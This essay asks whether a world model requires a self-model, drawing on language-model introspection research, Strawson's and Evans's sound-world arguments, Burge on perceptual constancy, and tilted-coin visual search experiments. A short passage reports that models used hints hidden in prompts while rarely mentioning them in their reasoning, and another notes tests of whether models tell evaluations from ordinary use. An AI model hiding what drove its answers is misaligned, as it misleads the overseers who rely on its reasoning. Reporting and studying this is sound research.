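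A large language model, a program that learns to predict text and can then produce it, is in a similar position. It learns about the world from text that people wrote, and some of that text is about language models. An article might describe the very system that is learning from it, but the article alone isn't enough for the system to identify itself as the subject. Developers make that connection possible by training the model to answer as an assistant with a particular name, or by giving it the name at the start of a conversation. It can then apply to itself whatever it has learned about the system of that name.

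The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) tested self-knowledge in models that are now out of date, including whether they could recognise their own writing and tell a test from ordinary use. Models further trained as assistants did better on it than the versions without that training, but no better on tests of general knowledge. That suggests developers can improve a model's knowledge of itself without improving its knowledge of the world.

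A model's fluent use of "I" reveals little about this. JP-B4 could use the word perfectly even though a different token guided its behaviour. In a language model's training text, "I" refers to countless people, so the model could learn how the word works without learning that it ever refers to the model.

Knowing which system is speaking also differs from having access to that system's internal states. A model could learn from text who developed it, or that models like it often make mistakes in arithmetic, but anyone else could learn this from the same text. Access to its own states would have to give the model information that others couldn't get this way. Philosophers call this privileged access, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. You can know that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to rely on what you say and do.

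### Whether models have privileged access

One way to test for privileged access is to compare how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues gave models extra training to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. The models predicted their own responses better than other models trained on the same facts did, so Binder and colleagues concluded that the models had privileged access. But the models may have differed in other ways that affected their predictions, and they needed the extra training to show strong signs of introspection.

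In their 2025 study of linguistic knowledge, Song and colleagues therefore tested models without extra training. They asked models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities they assigned to the sentences. Suppose one model gives a higher probability to "the keys are here" than to "the keys is here", while another does the reverse. If the first model can introspect, its judgement should agree with its own probabilities and not with those of the second. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

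Song and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Comsa and Shanahan, who had found that a language model could correctly identify its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. The temperature T controls how randomly the software picks each word. If the network gives word i a probability pᵢ, the software picks it with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum is over all the possible words. Suppose that there are two possible words, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the software picks the less likely word about 6 percent of the time. At 1.5, it picks it about 28 percent of the time. A sentence written at a high temperature will therefore contain more odd choices, and any careful reader can notice them.

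*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes how Song and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations. They used sentences generated at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. In one condition, a model wrote a sentence and then judged its own temperature. In the others, the same model or a different one judged the temperature from the prompt and the finished sentence. A model with privileged access should judge its own temperature better than a different model could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that the results instead suggested the models relied on surface clues in the text that anyone could use.

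This negative result is less surprising given that the software applies temperature after the network has calculated the probabilities. The network therefore has no internal record of the setting. A better test would involve something that happens inside the network.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic devised such a test, using a method called concept injection. Researchers first find a pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to a concept. They tell the model that they may inject a "thought" and ask whether it detects one, and they add the pattern to the network's activity while the model processes the question. In control trials, they inject nothing.

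Models could sometimes detect that researchers had injected a concept and name it correctly. In one trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 identified an injected pattern for "all caps". It reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept to it. Some other models did this too, but less often. But Lindsey doubts some of the details in the reports. The model described the injected thought as overly intense, which may have been an embellishment prompted by the wording of the question.

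A follow-up study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), told the model that half of the trials would be controls. A model that claimed to notice a thought every time would be right only in the half with an injection. The study therefore scored whether the model named the injected concept as well as whether it reported an injection.

Success in such a test may not amount to introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models couldn't reliably distinguish injected patterns from changes to their input. They suggest that the models detect an abnormality but not that someone has interfered with their internal states. The fruit flies in Heisenberg and Wolf's experiments did better at a simpler version of this task, since they responded differently to the same image motion depending on whether they had caused it.

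Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers have derived from the models' internal activity. If the labels depend on the topic of a sentence, for example, a model could predict them from the sentence alone. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input, and these did as well as the models. The original experiments therefore hadn't shown that the models have privileged access to their own activity.

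Models' explanations of their own answers are no more reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers hid hints about the answer in the prompt. Models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. The survey calls the evidence for privileged access in language models mixed overall. People make similar mistakes. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson discussed in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

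The result about grammar favours the separation claim. A model can use its knowledge of grammar to assign probabilities to sentences, yet be no better than an outsider at reporting those probabilities, so knowing grammar doesn't seem to require self-knowledge. But a model without privileged access may still have a self-model based on evidence available to everyone else, as when a person sees in a mirror that their hair needs cutting. And if Singh and colleagues are right that models detect abnormal activity, a model may have an internal signal that tracks one of its own states, even if it can't identify the cause.

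Language models that act as agents, using software tools over many steps, need such signals more. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) defines an agent's world model to include its own capabilities and limits as well as its tools and surroundings. By that definition, a world model is incomplete without a self-model. But this is a choice of terminology, and an engineer could still store information about the agent separately from information about its tools and surroundings.

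Upreti and colleagues also discuss MIRROR, a test of self-knowledge in 16 models from eight developers. The models failed to predict their performance on tasks that combined several skills, and their self-knowledge often failed to transfer to new areas or change with feedback. A model could also have internal signals about its own reliability without using them to choose what to do. Anderson and Perlis would probably not count an unused signal as representing the model as itself, because they think a token does this partly by guiding the agent's actions.

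## Strawson's world of sounds: does thought of an objective world require a self?

While Perry's shopper pushed his cart along one side of the counter, he assumed that the trail of sugar on the other side was still there. He thought of the trail as objective, meaning that it existed whether or not anyone perceived it. In *Individuals* (1959), the philosopher P. F. Strawson asked what a being needs to think of anything in this way. People have several senses and a body that moves, so it is hard to tell what their idea of an objective world depends on. Strawson therefore imagined a being whose only sense was hearing.

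### Meeting the same tune again

Strawson's former student Gareth Evans later named this being Hero. Strawson assumed that hearing alone gives no information about space. One sound can be louder than another, but Hero has no reason to think that the louder one is nearer. Real hearing may give some spatial information. *Restricted Auditory Aspatialism* gives the example of a tone that the writer often hears on walks at night and that sounds rather far away. The thought experiment doesn't depend on real hearing, though, because Strawson could stipulate that Hero's hearing gives no spatial cues.

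Mandik's *Objectivity Without Space* sets out the example step by step. Hero first needs to think of individual sounds, not only kinds of sound. Telling two sounds apart is easy, even when they are of the same kind, as when a C sharp plays, stops and plays again. It is harder for Hero to identify a sound as one it heard earlier that continued in the meantime. If Hero stops hearing a tune and later hears it again, there may have been one continuous performance or two separate ones. People often settle such questions by place. If you return to a room and a clock is ticking on the same shelf, you assume it is the same clock.

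Strawson gives Hero a substitute for place, which he calls the master-sound. It plays continuously behind everything else that Hero hears, and its pitch varies. Suppose that a performance of "Ode to Joy" is loudest when the master-sound is at C sharp. As the pitch rises, "Ode to Joy" fades and a piece by Bach gets louder. When the pitch falls again, the Bach fades and "Ode to Joy" returns. Hero can now treat the pitch of the master-sound as a position and draw conclusions like these:

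| What the master-sound does | What happens to "Ode to Joy" | What Hero can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at C sharp | It fades out | The performance has stopped |
| Rises from C sharp to F | It fades out | The performance is continuing unheard |
| Rises to F and soon falls back to C sharp | It fades out and returns | This is the same performance |
| Rises past F to A | It fades out and Hero hears it again at A | This is a second performance |

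A critic might object that there is no fact about which performance is which, and that Hero is only deciding what to call "the same". Mandik suspects that Strawson would agree. Strawson asked what sort of experience would give a being any use for the distinction between the same performance and a different one, and the master-sound gives Hero a use for it.

The first two rows of the table show why Strawson asks whether Hero must distinguish itself from what it hears. "Ode to Joy" fades in both, but in one case the music has changed and in the other only Hero's access to it has. If a performance can continue after Hero stops hearing it, the performance isn't one of Hero's states. To think of it as continuing, Hero seems to need to distinguish itself and its states from everything else. Strawson calls a consciousness that has a use for this distinction non-solipsistic.

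But nothing in the sound world is Hero. It has no body that it could hear, and no tune could do the hearing. Hero's only evidence of its position is the pitch of the master-sound, and "I have moved to F" and "the master-sound has moved to F" describe the same experience. The same question arose with the ant's home vector, whose two numbers could give either the nest's position or the ant's own.

### From the world to the self

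Strawson thought that in the most familiar sense, the sounds I don't hear now are audible at places where I am not. Evans developed this idea in "Things Without the Mind" (1980). The argument that grew from it has four steps:

1. To think of things as objective, a thinker must be able to think of them as existing while the thinker isn't perceiving them.
2. To make sense of this, the thinker needs some explanation of why it isn't perceiving them now.
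3. The explanation is that the thinker can perceive a thing only from the right place, even if the thing is there all along.
4. So the thinker must think of itself as being in one place and not in others.

If this argument is sound, the separation claim is false for any agent that thinks of the world as objective, because the agent would need at least self-representation, like the dot on the vacuum cleaner's map.

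Strawson considered an explanation that doesn't involve place. Hero might think it can't hear a tune because its hearing has failed. Strawson rejected this because he thought Hero could tell whether its hearing was failing or the world was fading only by spatial criteria.

Mandik argues that objectivity doesn't require space. In his version of the example, the master-sound is always one of three noises (a washing machine, a saxophone or a crying baby) instead of a pitch on a scale. If Hero hears the Bach with the baby, then something else, then the Bach with the baby again, it can count both hearings as the same performance. It can count the Bach with the washing machine as a different one. The three noises have no order, so they don't form anything like a space, but Hero can still identify a performance as one it has heard before.

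Mandik also denies that we must be able to perceive a thing twice for it to be objective. A flash of lightning would have happened even if nobody had seen it, but nobody can see the same flash again. He borrows a more extreme example from Chase Wrenn, who imagines particles called nihilons that vanish once someone has perceived them. Nobody could perceive the same nihilon again, yet we can conceive of one that nobody has perceived.

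Evans had two further arguments that thought of an objective world requires space. One is that such thought involves thinking of many things as existing at once, which Hero could not learn from hearing sounds in sequence. Mandik replies with a Hero who has always heard honks and dings in turn. One day it hears a honk and a ding together. It might take this for a new kind of sound, a "donk", but it already knows both parts, so it could also work out that they happened simultaneously. It would not have to think of them as in different places.

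Evans's other argument concerns properties such as colour. He found it unclear how redness, exactly as we experience it, could belong to an apple in a dark cellar. He thought we can make sense of the unseen apple's colour only by supposing that some spatial property of the apple would make it look red to us. Mandik compares seeing with describing. A chair that someone describes as Swiss can still be Swiss after they stop talking, and a chair that someone sees as brown can still be brown when nobody is looking. The comparison works only if seeing is a way of representing things, which the representational view of perception claims and naive realism denies.

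Mandik answers the four-step argument by arguing that unperceived things need not be elsewhere. He can imagine lying unconscious in a dark cellar, where nobody perceives him, not even himself. He would then exist unperceived without being elsewhere. This is a good objection to the third step, because it explains the lack of perception by the thinker being unconscious rather than in the wrong place. But it doesn't help the separation claim, because the explanation is still about the thinker. Hero could give up every idea of place and still need to think that it was asleep when the tune played.

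The second step is also open to doubt. *Perception of Continued Existence Unperceived (2020)* finds serious objections to all the current ways of working out Evans's proposal. It suggests that people get some of their evidence that things continue to exist unperceived from the way they are acquainted with objects in any experience, and not only from the particular objects they are perceiving.

### From the self to the world

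The other argument begins with the self and comes from Immanuel Kant, who wrote in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that the "I think" must be able to accompany all his representations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) explains, Kant thought that a person's experiences form a unity over time only if the person can be aware of them as their own. He thought that the "I" in "I think" is purely formal and only unifies experience, and that people don't find a self when they look inwards.

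Strawson reworked this idea in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), his book on Kant. He argued that experiences can belong to a single consciousness only if they are connected so as to amount to experience of an objective world. In *Unity, Objectivity, and the Passivity of Experience*, Gomes (2016) finds three claims in this argument. On the first, a self-conscious person must perceive objective things, such as a real apple. On the second, they need only have experiences that seem to be of such things, such as a hallucination of an apple. On the third, they must be able to think of things as objective.

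Gomes, in *Unity and Objectivity in Strawson and Cassam*, reconstructs the argument for the third claim. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A self-conscious person can ascribe experiences to themselves, as in "I am having an experience of a red apple".
2. To do this, they need the concept of experience.
3. To have that concept, they must understand that things can seem to be one way and actually be another.
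4. To understand this is already to think of things as being some way regardless of how they seem.
5. So a self-conscious person must be able to think of things as objective.

Gomes also considers whether the argument could rest on the word "I" instead of the concept of experience. Kant's formal "I" has too little content, since it is the same in every judgement and implies nothing about what the world is like. The concept of a person with a body would be enough, but it isn't clear that people need that concept to ascribe experiences to themselves. And to show that the concept implies a world of bodies, Strawson relied on the controversial principle that a concept is meaningful only if we can tell from experience when it applies.

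Hero could try to avoid "I" by saying "there is an experience of a honk", much as the eighteenth-century writer Georg Christoph Lichtenberg suggested that Descartes should have said "it thinks" instead of "I think". Gomes gives two reasons to doubt that this would count as ascribing the experience to oneself. One is that a thought can be about the thinker without being a self-ascription, as when Perry's shopper pointed at his own reflection. Hero's sentence seems even further from self-ascription, since it doesn't ascribe the experience to anyone.

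The other reason comes from Bernard Williams. Suppose one being hears a honk and another hears a ding. Then there is an experience of a honk and an experience of a ding, but no experience of both. To report this, the impersonal speaker has to say where each experience occurs, and these "places" function as subjects.

Strawson eventually gave up the argument's larger aim, which was to show that nobody could be self-conscious if they experienced only sense data, mental items that exist only while someone experiences them. Cassam (2016), in *Knowledge and Its Objects*, reports that almost thirty years later Strawson conceded that the argument "fails of its purpose". He had come to think that a being with only sense data could, in some circumstances, be aware of its experiences as experiences. Barry Stroud also argued in 1968 that such reasoning can show at most that we must believe in objective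 things, not that there are any.

Gomes thinks that Strawson's argument fails too, but he finds another argument from self to world in Kant. To ascribe experiences to ourselves, he suggests, we must be able to think of them as passive, meaning that their objects determine what we experience. A person can decide to imagine an apple but can't decide to see one on an empty table. If Gomes is right, thinking of an experience as one's own involves thinking of something the experience depends on.

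For the separation claim, the direction of the argument matters more than whether either version succeeds. If successful, both would show that a self-conscious agent must think about a world, not that an agent that thinks about a world must be self-conscious. They therefore bear on whether an agent can have a self-model without a world model, and only for agents that identify their experiences as their own. The industrial arm with a fixed model of its own body isn't a counterexample, because it doesn't ascribe experiences to itself.

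### Knowing that one has a body and feeling it

Both arguments are about what a being can think. In *Self and World* (1997), the philosopher Quassim Cassam argues that this tradition pays too much attention to thought and too little to the body. He distinguishes knowing that one is a physical object from being aware of oneself as a physical object, as people are in some forms of bodily awareness. A patient whose legs are numb knows they have legs but can't feel them, whereas someone who ducks under a low beam is aware of their height without thinking about it.

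Cassam claims that people can be self-conscious only if they are aware of themselves, the subjects who think and perceive, as physical objects among others. He also uses the connection between experiences and people against Strawson. Two people with exactly similar headaches have two headaches because each headache belongs to a different person. If experiences in general depend on their owners, it is hard to see how anyone could have the concept of experience without already thinking of people as part of the objective world. In that case, Gomes explains, Strawson can't start with the bare concept of experience and argue from it to an objective world.

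Cassam's distinction also makes Evans's conclusion less demanding. An animal that cannot think "I am here and the food is over there" could still feel its own body and see the food as within reach. More creatures would then meet the requirement for a self, so fewer could serve as examples of modelling the world without a self. Hero could not meet the requirement, since it has no body to feel.

In *Embodied subjectivity and objectifying self-consciousness*, Zahavi denies that this kind of bodily awareness presents the body as an object. When someone picks up a cup, their body is present to them, but not as one more thing in the room. If they could perceive things only by first perceiving their body as an object, they would need a point of view from which to perceive the body, and so on without end.

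Zahavi makes a similar point about recognising oneself. The physicist Ernst Mach made the same mistake as Perry's shopper when he took his own reflection on a streetcar for a shabby stranger. To recognise the man as himself, Mach needed to know something about himself already. If he had learned that by recognising some other object as himself, he would have needed still earlier knowledge of himself, and so on. Zahavi concludes that the most basic self-consciousness can't be awareness of an object. He thinks that every conscious experience includes an awareness of itself, even in infants and many other mammals.

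If Zahavi is right, nobody can experience a world without some kind of self-consciousness. But it doesn't follow that every agent with a world model has a self-model. His claim is about experience, so it gives no reason to think that an unconscious machine needs one. It also doesn't imply that conscious animals must represent themselves.

### A white wall in a dim corner

Tyler Burge thinks that Strawson and Evans both demand too much of perceivers. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he criticises the assumption that an individual can represent the physical world only if it also represents some of the conditions that make this possible. In *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity*, Coliva (2012) lists abilities that Burge thinks they wrongly require, including distinguishing how things seem from how they are, tracking one's own point of view through space, and being self-conscious.

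According to Burge, perceptual constancy is enough. This is the ability to represent something as the same even though its effects on the senses vary. Coliva's example is a white wall that looks the same colour all over, although the light on it is uneven. Suppose that the wall reflects 80 percent of the light that falls on it and that a dark coat reflects 8 percent. The window end of the room gets 500 units of light and the far corner gets 50. The amount that reaches the eye from a surface is roughly proportional to

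light reflected = reflectance × illumination

In the corner, the wall reflects 0.8 × 50 = 40 units of light. If the coat hangs by the window, it also reflects 0.08 × 500 = 40 units. An animal that responded only to the amount of light reaching its eyes could not tell the wall from the coat. If its visual system also estimates the illumination from the rest of the scene, it can divide the reflected light by that estimate. It gets 40/50 = 0.8 for the wall and 40/500 = 0.08 for the coat, so it represents the wall as pale and the coat as dark. If it misjudges the illumination, it will misrepresent the surface, so its state can be right or wrong about the wall itself.

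Nothing in this calculation stands for the animal. The visual system follows the rule automatically, without representing it, much as the planets follow Kepler's laws. The animal also doesn't need the idea that the wall would still be white if it looked away.

Other perceptions are harder to separate from the perceiver. Burge compares the content of perception to a map or sketch from the perceiver's own perspective, so an animal might see "a pale surface to the left". The animal still need not represent itself to see this. The robot's list of obstacles likewise gave distances from the robot, and this was only built-in dependence.

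Burge finds constancies in many animals that nobody would expect to have a concept of objectivity. Schwarz's *Review of Tyler Burge* discusses the jumping spider, which scans its surroundings and then takes a complicated but efficient route to its prey. It often loses sight of the prey on the way, so it seems to represent the location of something it can't see. This comes close to what Strawson wanted for Hero, but the spider supports the separation claim less clearly than the wall does, because the spider, like the ant, presumably has to keep track of its own movements as it walks.

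Schwarz objects that Burge merely stipulates that perception requires constancy. Burge denies that honeybees use perceptual capacities when they fly fast along a route, because their visual states lack the right constancies, although biologists describe those states as representing things. He also denies that path integration requires an animal to perceive spatial relations, so the ant wouldn't be one of his examples. If Schwarz is right that the standard is arbitrary, many more animals may represent objective things. That would support the separation claim if some of them do so without representing themselves.

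Another objection is that Burge leaves out consciousness. He thinks a perception can represent the world objectively whether or not it is conscious, and he cites blindsight, in which people with a certain kind of brain damage can correctly guess some features of things they say they can't see. *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* argues that conscious perception also makes an object's properties present to people, which helps explain how they know which properties their judgements are about. Even if this is right, it adds consciousness to Burge's requirements, not a self-model.

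### Perceiving something objective and thinking of it as objective

The best defence of Strawson and Evans is that Burge has answered a different question. The animals he describes represent objective things, but they don't think of those things as objective. Gomes draws this distinction and credits Burge with teaching it. Gomes's analogy is that everything either comes from India or doesn't, but people see most things without experiencing them as either. In the same way, an animal can see a wall that exists independently of it without experiencing the wall as independent or as dependent. Coliva makes a related point, that Burge wrongly treats Evans's conditions for thinking about particular things as conditions for perceiving them.

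This reply seems correct as a reading of Strawson, who asked whether Hero could have the concept of an objective particular. But anyone who gives it concedes a good deal to the separation claim, which doesn't require an agent to have that concept. An animal that represents a wall's true colour in changing light has a world model in the representational sense. Defenders of the four-step argument must then give up the claim that every world model needs a self-model, and say only that an agent needs one to think of the world as existing whether or not the agent perceives it.

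Some people would reserve the word "understand" for agents that can think this. By their standard, the animal perceives the world without understanding it, and the separation claim needs a more sophisticated example. Lewis's two gods may provide one. Each god knows every fact about his world, including which things neither god perceives. He also knows where both gods are, and so why each perceives what he does. He can therefore think of the mountains as existing unperceived, and explain why neither god perceives them, without knowing which god he is. He does, however, have a concept of perceivers and a full description of himself.

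Evans could reply that the gods start with a complete account of the world, whereas Hero has to build one from what it hears. If Hero never connected gaps in its hearing with its own position or state, it might have no reason to suppose that anything continued to exist unheard. This reply is plausible, but it shows only that the self is necessary for acquiring the idea of an objective world, not for having it. Similarly, the robot vacuum cleaner needed an estimate of its own location to draw the map of the floor, but the finished map could leave that location out.

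## A tilted coin: the representational view of perception

A finished map shows the floor from no particular spot, but people always see a room from wherever they are. So human perception may be unable to leave the perceiver out. Philosophers have long discussed this using the example of a coin. Seen face on, the coin looks round. Seen at a slant, it still looks round, but many people find that in some sense it also looks elliptical.

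Suppose a coin 24 mm across starts face on and someone turns it through 60 degrees, as if opening a door. Its outline stays 24 mm high but gets narrower. If d is the coin's diameter and θ is the angle of the turn, the width of the outline is

w = d cos θ = 24 × 0.5 = 12 mm

A face-on ellipse 12 mm wide and 24 mm high has the same outline. So does an ellipse 17 mm wide and 24 mm high that someone has turned through 45 degrees. The outline alone therefore leaves the object's shape open. The visual system also has to estimate the slant, from clues such as shading, the visible rim and the difference between the two eyes' views. In effect, it can then work backwards:

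d = w / cos θ

If it estimates the slant at 60 degrees, it gets 24 mm and represents the coin as round. If it estimates 50 degrees, it gets about 18.7 mm, and the coin looks oval. This is perceptual constancy again, as in Tyler Burge's example of a white wall in uneven light.

### What a person is aware of

H. H. Price and others defended sense-datum theory, the oldest of the main theories, in the first half of the twentieth century. According to this theory, a person looking at the tilted coin is directly aware of an inner item that really is elliptical. They perceive the coin only indirectly, because it causes the inner item.

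Modern representationalists hold that a person looking at a tilted coin is in a state that represents a round coin at a slant. In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge describes such states as having one element that singles out a particular thing and another that groups or categorises it. The state need not be round or elliptical, just as the word "round" isn't round. Being in the state makes the person aware of the coin, not of the state.

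Naive realists hold that the coin itself and the viewpoint from which the person sees it are both part of the experience. Turning the coin changes its relation to the viewer, so on their view the experience changes too, without any inner ellipse.

A naive realist can still accept that the brain estimates slants and widths during perception, and that these estimates can be wrong. Naive realism is therefore compatible with a perceiver having a world model in the representational sense, and challenges only the idea that seeing consists in having one.

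### The argument from illusion

Sense-datum theorists relied on an argument that starts from the coin's elliptical look:

1. The tilted coin looks elliptical.
2. If something looks elliptical to a person, there is an elliptical thing of which that person is aware.
3. So the person is aware of an elliptical thing.
4. The coin is not elliptical.
5. So the elliptical thing is not the coin.
6. The experience changes smoothly as the coin turns, so the person is aware of the same kind of thing when the coin is face on.
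7. So the person is never directly aware of the coin.

The decisive step goes from "something looks elliptical" to "there is an elliptical thing". The philosopher Howard Robinson, who defends this step, calls it the Phenomenal Principle. It clearly fails for some other appearances. A friend can look tired after a good night's sleep, and nobody concludes that something other than the friend must be tired. Gilbert Harman compares experience with searching in "The Intrinsic Quality of Experience" (1990). The explorer Ponce de León looked for the Fountain of Youth, which doesn't exist, but it doesn't follow that he was looking for something in his own mind.

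Defenders reply that shapes and colours are different. Price thought that when he saw a tomato, he could doubt whether it was a real tomato, but not that something red and round was present to him. But a representationalist can say that Price could be certain only that something red seemed to be there, which could be true even if nothing red was there.

Naive realists can also accept that the coin looks elliptical and deny that anything is elliptical. Bill Brewer, for example, holds that an object looks elliptical when, from the person's viewpoint, it resembles typical ellipses in ways that matter to vision. On this account, the tilted coin itself looks elliptical because its outline matches that of an ellipse seen face-on.

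The step from the tilted coin to the face-on coin is weak as well. J. L. Austin pointed out in *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962) that a piece of soap can look just like a lemon, although they are different kinds of thing. Even if seeing a tilted coin did involve an inner ellipse, experiences that change smoothly from one to the next need not all have the same kind of object.

Some philosophers reject the argument's starting point. Morales and Cohen, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, describe the range of views. John Locke thought we see only an oval and then judge that something round caused it. A. D. Smith and Eric Schwitzgebel deny that the tilted coin looks elliptical, while Alva Noë thinks experience includes both shapes. These philosophers reached incompatible conclusions mostly by introspection, so more introspection is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

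### The argument from hallucination

A naive realist who can explain the tilted coin still has to explain cases in which there is no coin. The argument from hallucination runs as follows:

1. A person could hallucinate a coin and be unable to tell the experience from seeing one.
2. No coin is part of the hallucination.
3. If a person cannot tell two experiences apart, they are experiences of the same basic kind.
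4. So no coin is part of the experience of seeing a coin either.

This argument doesn't use the Phenomenal Principle, and its conclusion is only that naive realism is false. To argue for sense data, a theorist has to add that the hallucinating person must be aware of something round. Representationalists can accept the argument without that addition. They hold that the person is in the same kind of state in both cases, but that it is accurate in one and inaccurate in the other.

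Disjunctivists, whose view goes back to J. M. Hinton in the 1960s, deny that two experiences must be of the same kind if a person can't tell them apart. When someone seems to see a coin, either they see one or they are in some other condition that they can't distinguish from seeing one. The two conditions need not share anything deeper. Two shades of paint can differ even if nobody can see the difference, and an experience could likewise have features that reflection on it doesn't reveal.

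Disjunctivists face a harder problem about the brain. Suppose a neuroscientist produces in a blindfolded person exactly the brain activity that a real coin would cause, and the person seems to see a coin. The same activity occurs when the person really sees a coin, so whatever it produced under the blindfold should be present then too. If that is enough to explain why a coin seems to be there, the real coin appears to add nothing to the experience.

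In "The Limits of Self-Awareness" (2004), M. G. F. Martin answers that all we can say about the mental nature of such a hallucination is that the person can't tell it, by reflection, from seeing a coin. The hallucination then has no further character that could make the real coin redundant. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the blindfolded person seems to see a coin rather than a spoon. Representationalists can explain this by what the state represents, which gives their theory an advantage but doesn't prove it.

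### Why an inner picture needs no inner viewer

Perceiving something by means of a representation is different from perceiving the representation. The common objection that representationalism traps perceivers behind a screen of representations confuses the two. Someone watching a football match on television sees the match by seeing the screen. Someone in the stadium relies on an image of the pitch on each retina to see the match, but doesn't see those images.

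René Descartes knew that an eye forms an image, and explained how to observe it by removing the back of an eye from a dead animal. In his *Optics* (1637), he warned against supposing that we see by looking at such a picture, as if we had another pair of eyes inside the brain. Suppose someone ignored the warning and adopted this rule:

To perceive a thing, one must perceive an inner representation of it.

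Then to see the coin, a person must perceive a representation r₁ of the coin. But r₁ is also a thing, so they must perceive a representation r₂ of r₁, then r₃, and so on. Seeing the coin would require an endless series of perceptions, each depending on the next.

Sense-datum theorists can avoid the regress by limiting the rule to external things and saying that people are aware of sense data directly. But they then accept that people can be aware of something without perceiving a representation of it, so they need another reason to deny that people can be aware of the coin in this way. The arguments from illusion and hallucination were supposed to provide one.

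Representationalists reject the rule. A representation works by affecting what happens next. The estimate of 60 degrees helps determine how the person turns their hand to pick up the coin, and no part of them has to look at the estimate first. The robot vacuum cleaner likewise steers by its map without a smaller robot inside to read it. So the representational view doesn't require a self to look at the representations.

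### Searching for an ellipse

Even without an inner viewer, perception might always include the perceiver's point of view. Morales, Bax and Firestone looked for evidence of this that didn't depend on introspection in *Sustained Representation of Perspectival Shape* (2020). They used visual search, a standard method. People take longer to find a red book among orange books than among green ones, presumably because red looks more like orange. If a tilted coin looks like an ellipse in some way, it should also slow the search for a real ellipse.

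Participants saw two coins on pedestals marked 1 and 2, and had to pick the truly elliptical one as fast as they could. The other coin was always round. In some trials it was face on, and in others it was tilted so that its outline matched the ellipse. Each participant did about 50 trials of each kind.

People responded more slowly when the round coin was tilted. Burge and Burge (2022), in *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived*, report that these responses took about 540 milliseconds in the first experiment. The philosopher Assaf Weksler, in a comment on Morales and Cohen's symposium, puts the slowdown at 50 milliseconds.

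The team then tried to rule out other explanations. In separate experiments they varied the height and width of the coins, made the coins move to give more clues about depth, and replaced them with squares and trapezoids. When participants in another experiment had to look at the coins for a full second before answering, the slowdown shrank to 16 milliseconds but didn't disappear. It also occurred with real wooden coins, which stayed in front of the participants for nearly half an hour.

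Burge and Burge went back to the data and found that people also made more mistakes when the round coin was at an angle. The pattern held in all nine experiments, including these five:

| Experiment | Correct answers, round coin face on | Correct answers, round coin at an angle |
|---|---|---|
| Coins on a screen | 98.5% | 94.6% |
| Moving coins on a screen | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| One-second delay | 96.3% | 93.7% |
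| Real coins, first experiment | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| Real coins, free viewing | 98.4% | 97.2% |

In the first experiment, the error rate rose from 1.5 to 5.4 percent. Burge and Burge think this undermines the claim that participants weren't confused about the true shapes. Morales and Firestone, in *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*, reply that they would expect more mistakes if the two objects look alike. The result would have been hard to interpret if people had been slower but more accurate, because they might have been taking extra care. This reply seems right.

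Burge and Burge also object that tilting the coin changes its shading and reveals its rim, so the two kinds of trial differ in more than the shape of the outline. But Morales and Firestone point out that a visible rim should make the round coin easier to tell from the ellipse, and people found the task harder when the coin was tilted.

A better objection is that the useful clues differ between the two kinds of trial. When the round coin is face on, the outlines alone show which object is the ellipse, but when it is tilted, the outlines match and the visual system has to rely on shading, the rim and other clues that Burge and Burge consider weaker. People might then be slower because the clues are weaker, whether or not a tilted coin looks elliptical to them.

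Morales and Firestone reply that the delay gave participants ample time to work out the shapes, and that everyone who saw real coins could identify them perfectly when not under time pressure. These points weaken the objection but don't remove it. A participant who knows both shapes still has to find the ellipse again in each trial, and a distinctive outline may make that faster.

### What the slowdown reveals about experience

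The tilted coin may also affect the search before anyone consciously sees it. Henke and Weksler (2024), in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search*, start from a widely accepted account in which an early process checks the whole scene at once for objects with roughly the right features, and attention then goes to the candidates one at a time. If the early process works on outlines, a round coin passes the check only when it is tilted.

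This could produce a delay of the right size. Suppose examining one candidate takes 100 milliseconds. If only the elliptical coin passes the early check, people examine one object. If both coins pass, half the time people examine the wrong one first, which adds 50 milliseconds on average. This explanation doesn't require the tilted coin to look elliptical in conscious experience.

Henke and Weksler cite experiments in which people searched for a target just after a cue flashed too briefly for them to see. The cue sped up the search if it appeared where the target would be and slowed it down if it appeared elsewhere, but only if it resembled what people were looking for. Such effects can be as large as the tilted coin's. Search times also don't always match how similar things consciously look. In another study, people found pale red among red and white unusually quickly, although they rated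 other pale colours as equally similar to their stronger versions.

The one-second delay was meant to exclude brief early effects of this kind. Henke and Weksler reply that the visual system keeps processing the scene while the coins are in view, so an early process can keep having an effect. They admit they are unsure how to interpret this experiment, since people normally found the ellipse in about half a second and should then have been waiting to answer.

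The experiments give good evidence that the tilted coin's outline still affects how people find and identify objects. They give much weaker evidence that the coin consciously looks elliptical, although Burge and Burge accept on other grounds that in one sense it does. Burge and Burge think people sense the elliptical projection without perceiving it, and that it affects how the visual state represents the coin but not what the state represents. Morales and Firestone claim only that the tilted coin and the ellipse share some aspect of their appearance, and leave open what that aspect is.

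They suggest a way to find out. People who see a red square and a green triangle very briefly sometimes report a green square, as if the colour had moved to the wrong object. The tilted coin's ellipticity might also move to a neighbouring object if it is a visual feature like colour, but it probably won't if it belongs only to the way the visual system represents the coin.

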